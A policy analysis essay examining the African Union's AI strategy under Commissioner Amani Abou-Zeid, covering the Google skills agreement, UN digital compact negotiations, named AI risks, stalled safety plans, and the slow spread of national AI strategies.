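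Google wants to train three million teachers and students by 2030. It is making Gemini Pro and its AI research assistant, NotebookLM, available for free. There is also a training programme for public officials. In *Africa's AI Opportunity*, Murito (2026), the Google director who signed the agreement, said that the free education tools would start in seven countries and that Google was supporting the training of 50,000 officials in Ethiopia. He described the aim as "digital agency", meaning Africa's ability to lead, create and solve its own problems with AI.

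Of the things Abou-Zeid asked for, the agreement helps most with skills and languages. The AU says the tools support local languages such as Amharic, and Murito says Google covers more than 40 African languages. Gemini models did well in the tests above, so free access to one could help a Hausa-speaking teacher sooner than waiting for an African-owned model would.

The AU's announcement does much less for ownership. It doesn't say who will own the data from schools and ministries, where Google will store them, or whether African countries will share in any profits. It lists cloud infrastructure as a priority but makes no commitment about who will own or control it. The Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank, argues that AI sovereignty will be hard to sustain without infrastructure for homegrown AI and control of data. By that standard, "sovereign AI" is a poor description of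 what the AU has announced so far.

The Kenyan technology site TechTrendsKE raised several of these objections in *The African Union Turns to Google on AI as Global Investment Accelerates*. It argued that training officials on one company's tools shapes what governments buy. Procurement contracts often run for three to five years and tend to favour the existing supplier at renewal, and switching becomes harder once staff build their work around a product. It also raised the concern that teachers' and pupils' use of Gemini would benefit Google's models more than African research.

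The worry about classroom data may be overstated. Murito promises "enterprise-grade data protection" for the education tools, a phrase that usually means a company won't train its models on customers' prompts. If Google keeps that promise, schools won't be giving it free training data, though they could still come to depend on its products.

The concern about dependence is stronger, and governments can address it in their contracts. TechTrendsKE suggests common procurement standards, rights to audit AI systems, and requirements that those systems work with other companies' products. The AU Commission could negotiate these terms once for the whole continent, but each government would still have to put them into its own contracts.

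## How does she want Africa to shape global AI rules, and which risks does she name?

Abou-Zeid wanted African governments to agree on a common position, argue for it at the UN, and then turn the agreed policies into national plans and laws. Since she left office, Africans have gained places in several new international bodies on AI. There is little evidence so far that a common position changed what other countries agreed to, and most African governments still had no national AI strategy in April 2026.

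She named the risks of unequal treatment, violations of rights, crime and harm to children online. In the statements found, she does not discuss loss of control, the possibility that people could become unable to direct or stop an advanced AI system.

### The ministerial meeting of June 2024

More than 130 ministers and experts met online from 11 to 13 June 2024 in a special session of the AU's committee on communications. They considered the Continental AI Strategy and the African Digital Compact, a broader statement of the continent's digital priorities. The AU meant both as Africa's contribution to a UN summit that September, where governments were due to agree on a Global Digital Compact covering digital cooperation and AI.

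The African Union reported that Abou-Zeid opened the ministers' session by calling for a continent-wide approach. She said that approving the strategy would give Africa "a common vision and path" for developing and adopting AI responsibly. In praising the Compact, according to the press office's paraphrase, she said she hoped Africa would be an innovator and producer as well as a consumer.

African states have practical reasons to negotiate together. In the Strategy, the African Union explains why so few Africans take part in international talks on AI. Most meetings are in rich countries, where travel is expensive, and African officials often don't hear about them or lack the technical knowledge to follow them. Many African experts who do attend have emigrated. A shared position helps with some of this, because a country with few diplomats to spare can rely on others' work. It also lets African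 states, which make up 54 of the UN's 193 members, vote together.

The ministers endorsed both documents unanimously. They called for a larger African role in global digital governance, and for training and knowledge transfer so that young people, companies and institutions could take part in the digital economy. They also asked the AU to organise a continental AI summit. The closest match to that summit is probably a conference the AU and the G20 held in Cape Town in September 2025.

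### From the African Digital Compact to the UN's

Abou-Zeid signed the foreword to the African Union's *African Digital Compact* (2024). She wrote that the AU Commission had developed the compact to prepare African countries for the UN negotiations, and that it represented "Africa's unified resolve". She promised a digital economy that "leaves no one behind". She didn't mention AI, but in his preface Moussa Faki Mahamat, then the Commission's chairperson, wrote that African countries had to coordinate their positions on AI governance and "speak with a unified voice".

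The Compact has ten pillars. In the one on AI, the AU asks member states to write national strategies, set up oversight bodies and take part in international talks. An appendix gives African negotiators guidance for the UN process, including the principle that states may govern their own cyberspace without outside interference.

Three of the AU's demands can be compared with what the UN agreed in September 2024:

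- **Representation.** The AU wanted "fair and significant representation" in the forums that set digital policy. The UN agreement led to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all member states, and a scientific panel on AI. This is the demand that came closest to success.
- **Money.** The AU wanted international organisations to give technical and financial support for digital skills and infrastructure. Alison Gillwald, who directs the African think tank Research ICT Africa, said that the final text had seen a "significant erosion" of funding commitments "beyond AI", according to Research ICT Africa's *Harnessing global cooperation*.
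- **Redress.** The AU wanted states to prevent, investigate and redress harm from cyber activities that begin on their territory. Gillwald said that commitments to redress had been weakened too, though she may have meant the word more broadly.

The loss of funding beyond AI matters for Abou-Zeid's wider case because she had argued that Africa needs electricity, connections and skills to benefit from AI, and money earmarked for AI won't pay for most of these. Gillwald still thought it was "perhaps a triumph" that such divided governments had agreed on anything.

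Even the success on representation is weak evidence of African influence. Many other countries also wanted a UN forum on AI. The AU had written its Compact around an existing UN draft and stated that its objectives "must align with the UN Global Digital Compact", so some of its position would have appeared in the final agreement even if African negotiators had no influence. None of the sources identifies a passage that changed because African negotiators insisted on it, which would be stronger evidence.

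### Inequality and rights at the Paris summit

In February 2025 Abou-Zeid represented the African Union (AU) at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which France and India hosted. The AU quoted her as saying that AI systems "that are not carefully designed can perpetuate existing inequalities". She called for frameworks to "safeguard the rights and freedoms of our citizens", but in the quoted remarks she doesn't say what these should contain.

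In the same press release, the press office praises AI that uses "alternative data" to judge whether people without bank accounts can repay a loan. It presents this only as a benefit, but it is also a good example of the problem. Such data might include mobile phone records. If fewer women than men in a region have their own phones, a lender's model will have less information about women, and the lender may turn down more of them without anyone intending it. A useful framework might require the lender to compare its refusal rates for men and women, and give applicants a way to challenge a decision.

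The press office also wrote, without a source, that AI tools were raising productivity by 30% for over 33 million smallholder farmers. Africa is usually estimated to have about that many smallholder farms, so the claim implies that AI has already reached nearly all of them, which is not credible when most Africans are offline. Abou-Zeid isn't quoted as making the claim.

### Misuse and children's safety

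Abou-Zeid wrote most fully about digital harm in *Harnessing the Power of Digital Transformation for Young People in Africa*, an essay for the 5Rights Foundation. The foundation campaigns for children's rights online, and she was a trustee. The essay doesn't discuss AI. It is undated but appears to predate her statements on AI by several years.

She pointed out that 41% of Africans were under 15, and that new rules were needed to protect children and other vulnerable groups online. She drew on the Malabo Convention, the AU's 2014 treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, which requires states to make it a crime to produce or spread child sexual abuse material using digital technology. She wanted governments to:

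- pass and enforce laws on privacy and cybercrime
- teach children about online safety from an early age
- set up teams to respond to cyberattacks
- cooperate across borders

She also argued that protection wasn't enough, and that girls and boys should learn the skills to use the internet well.

Much of this applies to AI unchanged. A law against making child abuse images can cover images made with AI if lawmakers define the offence broadly enough. But her proposal that states be able to "monitor and defend national networks" against attack needs more care, because a government could use the same equipment to watch its critics. The AU's Strategy lists unlawful surveillance among the risks of AI.

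She has said little about the misuse of AI specifically. In her foreword to the Strategy, she referred to "societal, ethical, security and legal challenges" without giving examples. The body of the Strategy is more specific, covering fraud, impersonation, deepfakes, election manipulation and attacks on critical infrastructure, as well as job losses, electronic waste and the water that data centres use.

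### Alignment and loss of control

At the June 2024 meeting, Nthati Moorosi, Lesotho's communications minister and chair of the committee's bureau, raised the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Moorosi wanted "the unique needs and contexts of Africa" to be considered when the world addresses it.

Moorosi was asking whose aims an AI system should serve. The question that matters most for loss of control is whether developers can reliably give a system any aim at all. Solving one wouldn't solve the other. For example, a company could consult widely in Lesotho about what its system should do and still fail to make the system do it.

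The AU comes closest to the subject in one line of the Strategy, which recommends that the Commission lead Africa's part in debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The Strategy doesn't explain what those risks are or what position Africa should take. This omission and Abou-Zeid's silence can reasonably be defended on the grounds that fraud and biased lending already affect Africans, while a handful of companies on other continents build the most advanced systems. But those systems could harm Africans wherever they were built, and a country with no influence over the developers has all the more reason to raise the matter at the UN.

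### What happened to the Strategy's safety plans?

The AU's Strategy mostly uses "safety" to mean security. A safe system is one that unauthorised people can't get into and whose data breaches are found and fixed quickly. The Strategy also briefly warns that a military AI system could wrongly predict a conflict and lead each side to arm itself in response to the other.

The AU planned an expert group on peace and security, an annual conference on AI safety and security, and a centre of excellence to analyse the risks. It set up the expert group, which advises on AI, governance, peace and security, in March 2025, and the group met in Nairobi that December, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the Ethiopian policy research organisation Amani Africa. In April 2026 the group was still drafting a common African position.

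The safety conference doesn't seem to have happened. In February 2026 African leaders decided to hold an annual AI for Africa Conference, following the one in Cape Town. But the Cape Town theme was AI's potential for "Africa's Development and prosperity", so the annual conference is a different kind of event. There is also no sign of the centre of excellence.

The AU has since become more worried about AI. Its Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts, first discussed the subject on 13 June 2024, the last day of the communications ministers' meeting. *From Optimism to AI Realism* (Dersso and Habu, 2026) describes that discussion as optimistic and the council's April 2026 session as a shift towards realism. At the April session, the council called for rules based on international humanitarian law and "meaningful human control". This call concerns human control of military AI,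 which is narrower than loss of control in general, but it goes further than anything in Abou-Zeid's statements.

### New seats since 2025

The AU's most prominent seat is in the G20, which it joined in 2023, before it had an AI strategy. A common position on AI therefore can't have won the AU that seat, but it could help the AU use it. Haddadi, speaking as the Commission's deputy chairperson, told the Cape Town conference in *Keynote Statement* that full membership made the AU responsible for "co-authoring outcomes". Haddadi was describing an ambition. Five months later, according to Amani Africa, African leaders were still discussing how to organise the AU to participate more effectively in the G20.

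The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. Spiniello (2026) writes in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* that its purpose was to broaden a discussion in which countries with less AI capacity had had little influence. It met in Geneva, the kind of expensive city the AU had complained about. In its submission to the Dialogue, the African Observatory on Responsible AI asked for travel funding and for sessions in African cities. It also wanted the UN to track and publish whose contributions shaped the final decisions, which would make it easier to tell whether African participation has any effect.

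Africa has the largest group of policymakers on the AI for Good Global Commission, according to *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* (Munga, 2026). President Paul Kagame of Rwanda co-chairs the commission, which the ITU launched on 2 July 2026. Its forty members include Abou-Zeid's successor as AU commissioner and the digital ministers of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo.

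The new commission is modelled on an earlier broadband commission, of which Abou-Zeid was a member. That commission made more than seventy recommendations over fifteen years. Munga credits it with shaping global priorities and helping to start a project to connect schools, but when it closed in 2025 it had missed several of its targets, including getting everyone online. Its members could recommend policies but couldn't fund or require them, and the AI commission's job is likewise to identify "pathways".

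Having many seats also makes it harder to present a common position. The AU now has an advisory group on AI, a department that runs the Strategy, and an official AI champion, Ethiopia's prime minister Abiy Ahmed (ENA, *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace*). Outside the AU, a new Africa Public Interest AI Council plans to advise governments (Njaaga, *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*). Dersso and Habu warn that the AU's own initiatives risk making its policy inconsistent, and want a single framework for all its institutions.

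### How many countries have a national strategy?

Abou-Zeid urged governments to turn continental AI policy into national policy, but they have been slow to do so. The AU counted six countries with stand-alone AI strategies in July 2024. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* listed 17 as of April 2026, leaving 38 of the AU's 55 members without one.

The rise from six to 17 overstates the pace of progress since the Strategy. The OECD dates Ghana's strategy to 2023 and Tunisia's to 2022, but the AU had counted both countries as still working towards one. Only Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Libya and Nigeria clearly adopted a first strategy in 2025 or later. Lesotho may have too, but the OECD also lists it as still drafting. The OECD lists Zimbabwe twice, under 2023 and 2026. Three more countries adopted theirs at some point in 2024. Kenya and Nigeria were already working on AI policy before the AU adopted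 its Strategy, so they might have adopted their own without it.

The AU planned to spend 2025 and 2026 on national strategies, fundraising and training. It would then review progress in 2027 and begin the main projects in 2028. Most countries still lacked a strategy near the end of the first phase, so many will probably not be ready for the second.

A national strategy can also do very little. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) found that most strategies lack indicators or reporting systems to track progress. Governments could often do more with laws they already have. Tech Labari counted 35 African countries with data protection laws, and the OECD argues that where regulators are short of staff and expertise, enforcing existing laws may work better than creating new institutions. Investigating one unfair lending system would do more to address the inequality Abou-Zeid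 described than publishing another document that promises ethical AI.

### Do non-binding texts and outside money limit African agency?

Critics can point out that the AU's policies aren't binding and that outsiders help pay for them. The African Observatory on Responsible AI describes a cycle of initiatives that start from nothing, run out of funds and collapse. It partly blames the lack of enforceable continental mandates. According to Tech Labari, only a few governments have dedicated multi-year AI budgets, and most rely on donors or on general technology budgets that are easy to divert.

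The AU also had outside help with its own documents, with Germany's development agency, GIZ, giving technical support for the African Digital Compact and UNESCO for the Strategy. But African officials led the work, African ministers approved the results, and nothing suggests that GIZ or UNESCO dictated the content. Dependence matters more once governments try to carry out the policies, because donors can choose which projects to fund and can stop funding them. The AU recognises this in the Strategy, arguing that AI development should rely mainly on African investment. Yet according to Munga, the $60 billion African fund announced in April 2025 had still not started operating by July 2026.

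The reply is that common positions bring seats and bargaining power, even when they aren't binding. The Observatory itself makes part of this case when it calls for states to put forward regional positions at the UN and notes that non-binding statements can have effects well beyond their region. Making the texts binding wouldn't necessarily be quicker either. The Malabo Convention, a binding treaty, took nine years to get the 15 ratifications it needed to come into force.

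There is better evidence that African states can win seats in global AI talks than that they can gain bargaining power. They have enough votes to matter at the UN, but a vote there doesn't oblige an AI company to do anything, and Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity. Its governments have more leverage over access to their own markets. If a dozen of them required the same safety tests before buying an AI system for hospitals, a company would have a commercial reason to comply. That would take national rules backed by money and staff. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* (2026) likewise argues that global governance isn't enough without stronger regional and national responses.
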